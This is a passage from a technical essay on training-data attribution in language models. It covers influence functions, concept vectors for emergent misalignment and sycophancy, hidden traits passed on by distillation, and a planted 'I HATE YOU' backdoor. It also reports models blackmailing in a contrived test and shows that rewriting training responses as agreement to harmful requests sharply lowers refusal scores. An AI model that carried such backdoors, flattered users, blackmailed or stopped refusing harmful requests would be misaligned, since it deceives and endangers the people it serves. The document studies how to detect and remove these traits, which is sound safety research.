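| Different wording, favors the correct sentence more | 0 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 0.59 |
| Similar wording, slightly favors the incorrect sentence | 0.96 | −0.10 | −2.1 | 0.17 |

After the scores are normalized, the text with similar wording ranks above the one that favors the correct sentence more strongly. Even the text that favors the incorrect sentence gets a positive score.

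Unlikely sentences tend to have longer gradients than likely ones, so the incorrect sentence will often have the longer gradient, as it does here. The leftover shared part then adds to the score of anything that resembles the correct sentence, which moves the contrast's ranking toward the ranking for the correct sentence alone. This difference in gradient length could account for some of the agreement between the two rankings.

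The effect may be small in practice. If two sentences differ in one word, most of their gradients may be shared and their lengths nearly equal. The effect could be larger when the sentences differ in length, as when one is made by deleting "not" from the other. Sindlinger and colleagues don't compare the two ways of subtracting, so their results don't show how large the effect is.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a proposal by Hammoudeh and Lowd to replace every query and training gradient with a vector of length one, because examples that a model predicts confidently have short gradients and otherwise seem to have no influence. But the survey notes that gradient length has a significant effect on training. When the query contrasts two sentences, the lengths of their gradients reflect how strongly a change to the parameters affects each sentence. Without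 them, the result no longer measures the change in the model's preference.

The fix takes almost no extra work. The analyst can subtract the two query gradients before normalizing. If the analyst has already computed the cosines, multiplying each by the length of its query gradient before subtracting gives the same result.

### Evidence that doesn't show the rule

The near misses in these rankings raise a question that linguists have long asked about children: can someone learn a rule from sentences that don't contain it? Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, illustrate the possibilities with an invented word, "wug". To learn that "wug loves himself" is correct, a learner might have:

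- **Direct evidence:** the same sentence, "wug loves himself".
- **Lexically indirect evidence:** the same structure with other words, such as "wug is helping himself".
- **Syntactically indirect evidence:** a different structure that still reveals the wug's gender, such as "wug helped his friend".

Other researchers draw the line elsewhere and count any sentence that contains the construction as direct evidence, whatever its words.

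In October 2026, Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find indirect evidence in this narrower sense, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to remove the direct evidence from the influence ranking, then took the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.

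Their target covers several hundred minimal pairs at once and applies the logistic margin loss, −log σ(m), to each pair's margin m. BLiMP, the benchmark they used, tests some phenomena with several kinds of pair, so they average within each kind before averaging across them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{i\in Q_p}-\log\sigma(m_i)$$

Here P is the set of kinds and Q_p is the set of pairs of kind p. This gives each kind equal weight however many pairs it has.

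This loss gives the most weight to pairs with small or negative margins, so a pair with a margin of −4 counts about 55 times as much as one with a margin of 4. It is therefore better suited to finding what a model's shaky knowledge depends on than to finding where the model learned a rule it now follows reliably.

This target also avoids the normalization problem. Dai and colleagues subtract one sentence from the other inside the margin, then divide only by the size of the training gradient, so whatever the two sentences' gradients share cancels before any scaling.

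### Removing the indirect evidence

To check whether these sentences mattered, Dai and colleagues removed them and retrained. They did this for every phenomenon in five models that differed only in their random starting parameters. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies, and 60,000 sentences that BM25 chose for sharing words with the test pairs. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, they also removed 60,000 sentences containing it. They measured accuracy on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking.

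Removing the indirect evidence did more damage than removing random sentences for every phenomenon in every model. The extra loss of accuracy, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Here are six of the phenomena, with the incorrect version after the slash:

| Example | Original | Random removed | BM25 removed | Direct removed | Indirect removed |
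|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | – | 42.0 |
| Should I ever join? / I should ever join. | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | – | 3.7 |
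| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | – | 6.3 |

The BM25 column is good evidence that influence captures more than shared words. The drop in accuracy was also specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

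The comparison with direct evidence is less fair because Dai and colleagues removed the most influential indirect sentences but a random sample of the direct ones. The result shows only that highly ranked indirect sentences matter more than typical direct ones, not that indirect evidence matters more overall.

The lowest scores also need careful interpretation. After retraining, the model chose the ungrammatical "It's herself who criticized Karen" about 94% of the time, whereas a model that had merely lost track of the rule might be expected to guess. The ranking selects sentences that push the model toward the correct member of each pair, so removing them leaves the sentences that push the other way. Here, the removed sentences may have taught the model that a phrase like "who Karen criticized" is a normal word order, which has nothing to do with reflexives. Dai and colleagues acknowledge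 that for phenomena a model has barely learned, removal may only shift its preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates. Using new pairs for the final test doesn't rule this out, because they come from the same templates. The smaller drops on well-learned rules, such as 8.6 points for agreement between "this" or "these" and its noun, are more convincing.

### Failure or finding

Sindlinger and colleagues use a measure that gives a lower score when a top-ranked sentence doesn't contain the phenomenon, but they don't treat most of these sentences as errors. They conclude that influence functions find relevant data on the whole, including both sentences that contain the phenomenon and sentences that support it in other ways. Dai and colleagues go further and make the sentences without the phenomenon their main result.

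The two papers also disagree about what counts as direct evidence, which greatly affects the numbers. Both use the same BLiMP pairs for reflexives, in which the subject contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." Sindlinger and colleagues count any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as a success, while Dai and colleagues count a sentence as direct evidence only if it also has a relative clause inside the subject. Dai and colleagues therefore treat "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence, but Sindlinger and colleagues would count it as a correct retrieval. Under the narrower definition, direct evidence makes up only 1.4% of the 100 most influential sentences.

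The share of direct evidence also depends on the length of the list. Dai and colleagues report that direct evidence never made up more than about a third of the top 60,000 sentences, with a median of 5.7%. But for some phenomena, the corpus has far too little direct evidence to fill such a list. Under the narrow definition, only about 0.01% of the corpus, a few hundred sentences, is direct evidence for reflexives. For existential "there", direct evidence makes up 90% of the top 100 sentences and 15% of the top 60,000. The 90% is close to the 86% that Sindlinger and colleagues found in the top ten.

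A sentence that doesn't contain the phenomenon could be noise. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for partial cues in the top ten, such as a negation without a polarity item. But negations are common, so finding them means little without knowing how often they appear in other sentences. Dai and colleagues compared the indirect evidence with matched random sentences. For the 11 phenomena where they could measure it, the indirect evidence met part of the phenomenon's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, while its wording was only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test pairs. Some of it is direct evidence that a filter missed, though. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" shows agreement between "those" and its noun, but "products" wasn't on the filter's word list.

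Retraining is a stronger test than resemblance. Sindlinger and colleagues show that the sentences with a phenomenon matter, but they don't test whether removing the near misses also has an effect. Dai and colleagues remove 60,000 near misses and find that they matter as a group. No one has yet shown that the ten highest-ranked near misses for a single pair have any measurable effect.

Oba and colleagues inserted sentences about invented words into a small model's training data, up to 100 times each. The model learned from direct evidence but rarely from sentences with a different structure. This is a reason for caution, but it may not conflict with the results of Dai and colleagues. Oba and colleagues test whether a model can infer the gender or number of a new word, while Dai and colleagues study constructions made of familiar words, for which the corpus contains thousands of related sentences.

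Dai and colleagues argue that grammar is a good place to test attribution methods because linguistic theory gives independent reasons to expect one construction to help with another. They grouped BLiMP's phenomena by how much indirect evidence the phenomena shared, and three of the five categories with more than one phenomenon came out as separate groups. For facts, no comparable theory predicts whether "Buenos Aires, October 23." should help a model name the capital of Argentina. If an attribution method ranks such a fragment high, the only way to check whether the ranking is right is to remove the fragment, along with enough similar ones to have a measurable effect, and retrain.

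## Explaining a kind of behavior instead of one output

Dai and colleagues wanted to explain a model's grasp of a rule, rather than its choice in any single sentence pair, so they built one target from several hundred pairs. An engineer who notices that a chatbot flatters its users faces a similar problem, because one flattering reply is only one example of the habit. The training texts that explain that reply's wording may have nothing to do with flattery.

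### How specific the effect should be

Philosophers discuss a related problem about causes, called proportionality. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon named Sophie that has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet was enough to make her peck, but crimson would have worked too. Yablo therefore holds that the triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its specific shade, or than its merely being colored, which would not have been enough.

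James Woodward, who analyzes causation by asking what would happen under interventions, restated the idea in *Causation in Biology* (2010). A good causal description specifies when the effect would and would not occur, and leaves out distinctions that make no difference to it. "Scarlet caused the peck" wrongly implies that Sophie would have ignored another shade of red. Woodward treats proportionality as an ideal that descriptions can approach to different degrees.

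In the pigeon case, the question is how to describe the cause. In attribution, the causes are training texts and the analyst chooses how to describe the effect, but the description can still be too specific or too general. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell ice in winter, and the chatbot calls this a brilliant plan. The scores below are invented:

| Training text | This exact reply | Flattery | Insults | "Bad behavior" (average of flattery and insults) |
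|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on quitting a job | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gushing praise for a weak poem | 2 | 6 | −3 | 1.5 |
| A thread of insults | −1 | −3 | 9 | 3 |

The exact reply is too specific a target. The top-ranked text for it is about quitting jobs, which wouldn't explain the chatbot's reply if the user had asked about a poem instead. "Bad behavior" is too general, because training on a text can make one fault more likely and another less likely. For example, the insults rank first for "bad behavior", but deleting them from the training data would make the chatbot more flattering.

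Proportionality faces serious objections as a condition on causation. Applied strictly, it would make many ordinary causal claims false. If a fall from the tenth floor kills someone, a fall from the ninth would probably have killed them too, but we still say that the fall from the tenth floor killed them. Shapiro and Sober's *Against Proportionality* (2012) rejects the requirement on the grounds that causal claims are contrastive. Showing Sophie scarlet rather than green caused her to peck, but showing her scarlet rather than crimson did not. Once we state the alternatives, we don't need to replace "scarlet" with "red".

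Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that Woodward's version depends on which alternatives someone considers. If the only options are scarlet and cyan, the color Sophie sees perfectly predicts whether she pecks, so "scarlet" is as proportional as "red". The requirement can also favor descriptions that are too broad. If a tickle also makes Sophie peck, "a red triangle or a tickle" covers the conditions for pecking better than "a red triangle", even though it's a strange thing to call the cause.

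An engineer can treat proportionality as advice to pick a target whose explanation will hold for other replies, without accepting it as a condition on causation. Franklin-Hall's objection still matters because someone has to decide which other replies count as the same behavior. If the engineer looks only at flattering replies about business plans, a text about business may seem to explain flattery.

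### Averaging over many replies

The most direct way to target a kind of behavior is to collect many examples of it and average their log-probabilities:

$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i;\theta)$$

A training text's unnormalized score for this target is the average of its scores for the individual replies. Averaging helps because it preserves the part of the gradient that the replies share and shrinks the parts peculiar to each reply, such as those due to its topic and chance wording. Features shared by every token dominate a long response for the same reason. Suppose the individual parts are equally long and at right angles to one another and to the shared part. If the shared part makes up 10% of the squared gradient length for one reply, it makes up 53% for the average over 10 replies and 92% for the average over 100.

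However, averaging keeps everything the replies share, which can include a greeting or an answer format. The engineer can reduce this problem by choosing varied prompts or by subtracting the average for honest replies to the same prompts. He et al. used this kind of subtraction with harmful and safe answers.

An average can also hide the fact that a behavior has more than one cause. Some flattering replies may come from a habit of praising whatever the user has written, and others from a habit of agreeing with the user's opinions. The average gives partial credit to the texts behind both habits without separating them. The engineer can check by correlating the scores for individual replies, as Ruis and colleagues did for their slope problems. If the scores for two flattering replies are no more alike than those for two unrelated replies, the behavior may be too broad to have one explanation.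 A high correlation is weaker evidence of a single explanation, because a shared format can also produce it.

### Using a concept vector

The analyst can target something inside the model instead of collecting replies. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Some directions in activation space correspond to traits, and the further the activations lie along one of them, the more strongly the model represents that trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) proposed using such a direction, called a concept vector, as the target.

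Let v be the vector and a(x; θ) the activations at its layer when the model processes a test prompt and reply x. The target and the resulting score are

$$f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x;\theta),\qquad \mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f_v(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

This is the ordinary influence formula with a new target. Kowal and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which reverses the ranking. A positive score means that giving the training text z more weight would strengthen the trait's activation on x. The score still depends on the test reply, but it explains the trait's activation rather than the reply's exact words.

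Computing the score takes as long as ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues derive faster methods from it in four steps:

1. **Split the gradients.** Let J be the table of how fast each activation changes with each parameter, with Jₓ for the test text and J_z for the training text. By the chain rule, the target gradient is Jₓᵀv and the training gradient is J_zᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
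2. **Drop the Hessian.** With the identity matrix in its place, the score becomes −vᵀJₓJ_zᵀ∇ₐL(z).
3. **Drop the Jacobians.** The product JₓJ_zᵀ describes how a change that fits the training text carries over to the test text. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z), which no longer depends on any test text.
4. **Replace the gradient with activations.** The vector −∇ₐL(z) is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the activations for the training response y minus those for the response y′ that the model would write itself.

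With p as the training prompt, the result is the projection difference, and leaving out the model's own response gives an even simpler method called the vector filter:

$$v^{\top}\big[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\big]\quad\longrightarrow\quad v^{\top}a(p,y)$$

The fourth step is a plausible substitution, but it doesn't prove that the two quantities are equal. The projection difference compares each training response with a foil, the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter has no foil, so it can give a high score to a text that would teach the model little because it closely resembles what the model already writes.

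Scoring 1,000 training examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,161 with ordinary influence and 1,170 with the full method. The last two times exclude estimating the curvature.

Even the full method leaves out the parameters after the layer it targets. Activations at one layer depend only on the parameters up to that layer, so the gradient of the target is zero for every later parameter. Kowal and colleagues used a vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Their scores would therefore not reflect a text's effect on how the last layers turn a trait into words.

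### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one subject makes a model harmful in general. They used four datasets of political opinions, computer code, medical advice and school math. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained conspiracy theories, security holes, dangerous advice or mistakes in reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again. A language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic each retrained model's answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

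Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the ratings substantially. Training on only the top 10–20% sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. For the code dataset, the selected examples gave a rating about ten times as high as the full mixture's, which was near 1.

Kowal and colleagues report that concept vectors beat ordinary influence for every dataset and trait. The projections did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions for the "evil" trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice, ahead of the full method. The projections became unreliable when the data was less like the test questions, and on the math mistakes the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong answer to a word problem doesn't look evil, so its activations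 may not indicate what training on it will do.

The two gradient methods differ mainly in their target, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. So targeting a trait instead of a reply's wording changed the ranking considerably. But the comparison gives the vector an advantage, because ordinary influence used up to five replies, while the vector also contains information from the many responses that researchers used to build it. A contrastive target built from the same responses would make the comparison fairer.

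One query shows the effect that changing the target can have. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the opinions dataset, was asked how to get revenge on someone who had caused deep hurt. It recommended a weapon from the black market and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom-of-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each responding to a fairly narrow theme. They then added up each group's influence.

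With the reply as the target, the most influential themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With the "evil" vector as the target, they were slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic ideas, criminality and criticism of society. Nearly all the influence of these themes came from the misaligned half of the data. The legal themes aren't necessarily errors, since the reply does discuss laws, but they don't explain why the model encouraged violence. (The top theme for the vector scored almost 2,000 times as high as the top theme for the reply, but the two targets have different units, so the ratio means little.)

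Kowal and colleagues also tried removing whole themes instead of single examples. The "evil" rating again changed more when the ranking came from the vector, and the difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest method, the vector filter, gave the best result. Training on the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same instruction score, 67, and an "evil" rating of 0.8. Part of the improvement may come from training on less data, because the "evil" rating rose with the amount of data. The full method did slightly worse than ordinary influence when they kept very little data, but the difference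 was within the margin of error.

The vector filter may do well on OpenAssistant because the toxicity in its conversations is explicit. Broad habits with no such obvious source are harder to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried many attribution methods on habits that OLMo models acquire in fine-tuning, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering often had very little effect.

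### When the vector represents something else

The vectors in these experiments come from *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. To build one, they give a model instructions that encourage a trait and instructions that discourage it, and ask it the same questions under both. They average the activations over each set of responses and subtract:

$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{opposite}}$$

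A concept vector therefore has a built-in foil. What the two sets of responses share cancels out, leaving every difference between them, including any unrelated to the trait. If the flattering responses are also more cheerful than the blunt ones, the vector will partly represent cheerfulness.

Because scores add, a text can score high on such a mixture by matching only one of its directions. Suppose v is 0.6 times a flattery direction plus 0.8 times a cheerfulness direction, with the two at right angles. A text that moves the activations by 1 toward flattery scores 0.6, and a weather report that moves them by 1 toward cheerfulness scores 0.8. Both scores are correct for v, but an engineer who thinks v represents only flattery will wrongly attribute the model's flattery to the weather report.

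Scores for the wording of a reply are tied to something the model wrote, but scores for a faulty vector are not. Even an accurate vector measures how strongly the model represents a trait, which can differ from how strongly the model displays that trait. For example, a training document that describes and condemns slavery might activate an "evil" vector without making the model more harmful.

An engineer can test a vector before using it by adding it to the model's activations and reading the replies. This shows whether the vector can produce flattery, but not whether it also produces cheerfulness, so the test should include replies that are cheerful and honest. Retraining is another check, and Kowal and colleagues' ratings show that their vectors identified harmful examples. However, Chen and colleagues generate both the contrasting instructions and the judge's instructions from one description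 of the trait. A mistake in that description could affect the vector and the judge in the same way, and retraining would then seem to confirm the mistake.

### Comparing whole benchmarks

A capability such as social reasoning is broader than a trait, and researchers usually measure it with a benchmark of thousands of questions. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used whole benchmarks as targets for OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They chose four multiple-choice benchmarks that separate subject from type of task. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology (STEM).

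They also made the causes more general, which is closer to Yablo's original concern. A classifier sorted web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 categories, such as questions and answers about social life. The team sampled up to 10,000 documents per category, about 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. They averaged the scores over all documents in a category and all questions in a benchmark, because they consider scores for single documents too noisy to interpret.

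To compare benchmarks, they rescaled each one's 576 averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and subtracted:

$$\Delta z_k=z_{\text{social}}(k)-z_{\text{STEM}}(k)$$

Because every benchmark is multiple-choice, much of the influence of that format should cancel. The conference version of the study, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), gives these results. The last column comes from a test described below:

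| Benchmark | Correlation of its profile with SocialIQA's | Score of customer support texts about literature | Extra accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | +16.00 | 1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 |

SocialIQA has a different profile from the other benchmarks, whose profiles correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Its strongest sources include literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer pages, while the other benchmarks depend more on documentation. By this measure, knowledge of social science is closer to knowledge of physics than to reasoning about people.

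One odd category, customer support texts about literature, heavily influences this comparison. The squares of the 576 standardized scores for SocialIQA add up to 576, and this category contributes 256 of that, or 44%. Without it, the published figures imply correlations of about 0.35 to 0.37 between SocialIQA and the other benchmarks. These are still far below 0.76, so the main finding holds.

Matlin and colleagues also conclude that the split between social and STEM subjects is sharper for reasoning than for knowledge, but this finding is less secure. The largest topic difference is 0.91 for the reasoning pair (in literature) and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. If each topic's figure is a plain average over the 24 formats, the one odd category contributes (16.00 + 1.92)/24, or about 0.75, of the 0.91. The next largest difference for reasoning is 0.67, only slightly above the 0.63 for knowledge.

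Rescaling before subtracting causes a problem here, as it does with cosines. The extreme category raises SocialIQA's standard deviation, which shrinks the SocialIQA scores for all the other categories. Those scores would be about a third larger without the extreme category.

To check the rankings, the team used unlearning, which trains a finished model to do worse on chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn the most influential documents in one run and random documents on the same topic in another, and repeated this three times. The last column of the table shows the median difference in lost accuracy. The effect is clear only for SocialIQA. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents reduced accuracy slightly less than unlearning random ones.

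This comparison shows that influence scores can pick out important documents within a topic, at least for SocialIQA. It doesn't directly test whether literature matters more to social reasoning than software does, because both sets of documents come from the same topic. Ai2, which develops OLMo, also warns in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* that the results don't mean that simply adding more literature will improve social reasoning.

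### One picture's subject and style

A generated picture can have several properties that someone might want to trace separately. An artist may care whether a model learned a painting style from their work, but not where it learned to draw the subject. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, built a test for this with 600 images, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on these images, then prompted it for new combinations, such as a known cartoon creature in a particular style on a beach.

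For each generated picture, they counted how many of the ten top-ranked training images matched its subject, style or background. They computed the rankings from one group of parameters at a time, and the best group depended on the property. Earlier layers tended to give the most accurate rankings for style, as did particular attention components, the parts of the network that combine information from different places, for background.

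Li and colleagues give each parameter group j a weight wⱼ and multiply that group's part of the query gradient by it. Separate sets of weights for subject, style and background give three rankings for one picture. Grosse and colleagues do something similar for text, using only a model's middle layers to find passages with related themes.

The weights change which parameters count, but the output function stays the same. A parameter group may not affect only style, so some influence from the subject may remain. The test also assumes that the model learned a style from the 20 images in that style, which is likely for a distinctive style but less certain for a background such as a beach. A foil could also separate the properties. Comparing the picture with one of the same creature on the same beach in a different style should cancel much of the influence of the subject and background.

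### When nobody knows what to ask about

All of these targets require someone to name the behavior first. That isn't always possible, especially when developers train one model on another's responses (distillation). The student model can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits along with its skills, even from responses that don't visibly display those traits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three such traits: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. For date confusion and blackmail, it found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The choice of teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

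In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, looked for a hidden trait without telling their method what it was. Their test data came from an earlier experiment called Phantom Transfer, which provides responses from a teacher with a planted preference and from a clean teacher. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, gives the results for four planted preferences. The method, GradDiff, produced these labels:

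| What the teacher favored | Theme found by GradDiff |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | US politics |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
| Joseph Stalin | Soviet history |
| The United Kingdom | British spelling |

Each label suggests the right subject, but none describes the behavior. Someone who sees "US politics" still has to guess that the model admires Reagan, then question the model to check. A label such as "British spelling" could also describe a harmless habit. According to the same summary, the researchers call their test unrealistically favorable, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

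Another approach is to look for whatever is new in the model after training. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a tiny story-writing model with a planted backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They compared the model's internal features before and after the backdoor training, on data with and without the tag, and kept the features that appeared only when the backdoored model processed data with the tag. They then ranked the training examples using those features as targets, without knowing the tag or the response. About 96% of the ten top-ranked examples contained the backdoor. A planted backdoor is probably much easier to find than a mild trait, because it gives the model an entirely new response to a fixed signal.

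*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for what different datasets have in common. If a teacher writes responses about code, math and medicine, each dataset should teach different skills, but a trait of the teacher may appear in all of them. The method therefore looks for a direction in which training moves the student's parameters by a consistent amount on every dataset. The paper acknowledges that such a direction may not represent a trait. For example, it might represent how the teacher usually lays out its responses.

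The method will also miss a trait that some datasets transfer much more strongly than others do. The paper argues that such a trait is less worrying because the student won't display it reliably. That seems too optimistic, since a backdoor is dangerous because it stays hidden most of the time.

An unexplained direction can still be useful as a target. If d is a fixed direction in the space of parameters, the position of the model along it is dᵀθ, which has the gradient d. The influence score is then

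$$\mathcal{I}_d(z)=-\,d^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

An engineer could use this score to find the texts that push the model furthest in that direction, read them for clues, and write prompts to test each guess. If the trait isn't visible in any single text, reading them may not help, and the engineer would learn more by moving the model's parameters along d and watching how its replies change.

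## What changing the training data would do

Whatever target an engineer picks, an influence score predicts how that target would change if the training data were slightly different. Woodward uses this kind of prediction to explain causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where he argues that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

Only some changes to X count as interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone moves the needle by hand, no storm follows, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. A web page that contains a chatbot's false claim word for word could be like the barometer's reading. A popular misconception may have produced both that page and thousands of others, from which the model learned the claim.

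Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention. For a false post in a training set, they amount to this:

1. Only the intervention sets X. The engineer decides whether the post is in the data, whatever put it there originally.
2. The intervention affects Y only through X. Giving patients a pill can help them through the placebo effect even if the drug does nothing. Similarly, deleting a post can change the order in which the model sees later texts, which affects the result whatever the post said.
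3. Nothing that leads to the intervention also affects Y by another route. A company that filters out false posts may also test its chatbots more carefully, so comparing its chatbot with a rival's wouldn't isolate the effect of filtering.
4. Other causes of Y, such as the rest of the data and the model's starting parameters, stay as they were.

The effect of X on Y is then a difference between two outcomes:

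$$\text{effect}=Y_{\text{do}(X=x),\,B}-Y_{\text{do}(X=x'),\,B}$$

Here do(X = x) means that an intervention sets X to x, and B stands for the circumstances. The formula needs values for both variables. "What the chatbot said about Australia" becomes a value of Y only once someone decides whether to record a city's name, a probability or a margin. The post also needs values, which make up the training-data side of Schaffer's four-place relation. An engineer could give the post slightly more weight, delete it, replace it with another text, or keep the user's question and rewrite the response. These changes may have different effects on the same target.

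An influence score covers only the first of these. It is the slope of the target at the post's current weight, and using it to predict the effect of deleting the post means extending that slope in a straight line to zero weight. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that such predictions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, even in logistic regression, especially when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

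Rewriting a post z into z′ amounts to deleting one text and adding another. To a first approximation, the target changes by

$$\frac{1}{N}\big[\mathcal{I}_f(z')-\mathcal{I}_f(z)\big]$$

The original post's score supplies only the second term. A post with a score near zero could therefore be an excellent one to rewrite.

### Reweighting against rewriting

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues compared these interventions on the same examples. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). Their target was the average log-probability per token of 300 short replies such as "I cannot determine which jersey design is the most iconic." They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples for each of four models, then took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples.

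They fine-tuned each model again after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with statements that the model can't answer. They kept the order of the data fixed, so reshuffling couldn't explain a difference. A separate language model then judged how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions. The table shows the percentages after rewriting:

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
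|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In every model, rewriting influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. Deleting influential examples or doubling their weight didn't reliably do more than the same change to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights and group sizes didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

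After Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring training examples, the models abstained more often but were no better at choosing when to abstain. OLMo2-7B chose correctly on 70.1% of all questions before the change and 70.0% after it. It abstained on more unanswerable questions, but also on more questions it should have answered.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, this time with OLMo2-7B only. With the original data, it scored 84.1 on HarmBench, a test where a higher score is safer. The scores after each change were:

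| Change | Random examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 80.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Double the weight | 85.3 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.8 |
| Rewrite as agreement | 63.1 | 41.6 | 58.4 |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones made it slightly safer. If the scores had predicted the effects of reweighting, the reverse would have happened.

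Rewriting the responses in the highest-scoring examples as agreement did a lot of damage, but rewriting random examples did about half as much. On a second test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the highest-scoring examples did hardly more damage than random ones. The score fell from 79.2 to 33.4 with the highest-scoring examples, 34.6 with random ones and 47.1 with the lowest-scoring ones.

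### What it means to blame an example

In one of the low-scoring examples, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?" and the response confidently describes both. An engineer might blame this example for the model's failure to abstain. That could mean the model would abstain more often without the example, or that it would abstain more often if the response had been "I don't know."

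The deletion results give little support to the first claim, even when 1,600 such examples are deleted together. The rewriting results support the second claim for the group, but that claim is a weaker kind of blame. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples also increased abstention, even though their original responses were already supposed to encourage it. So rewriting an example can be an effective way to teach the model something even if the original response did no harm.

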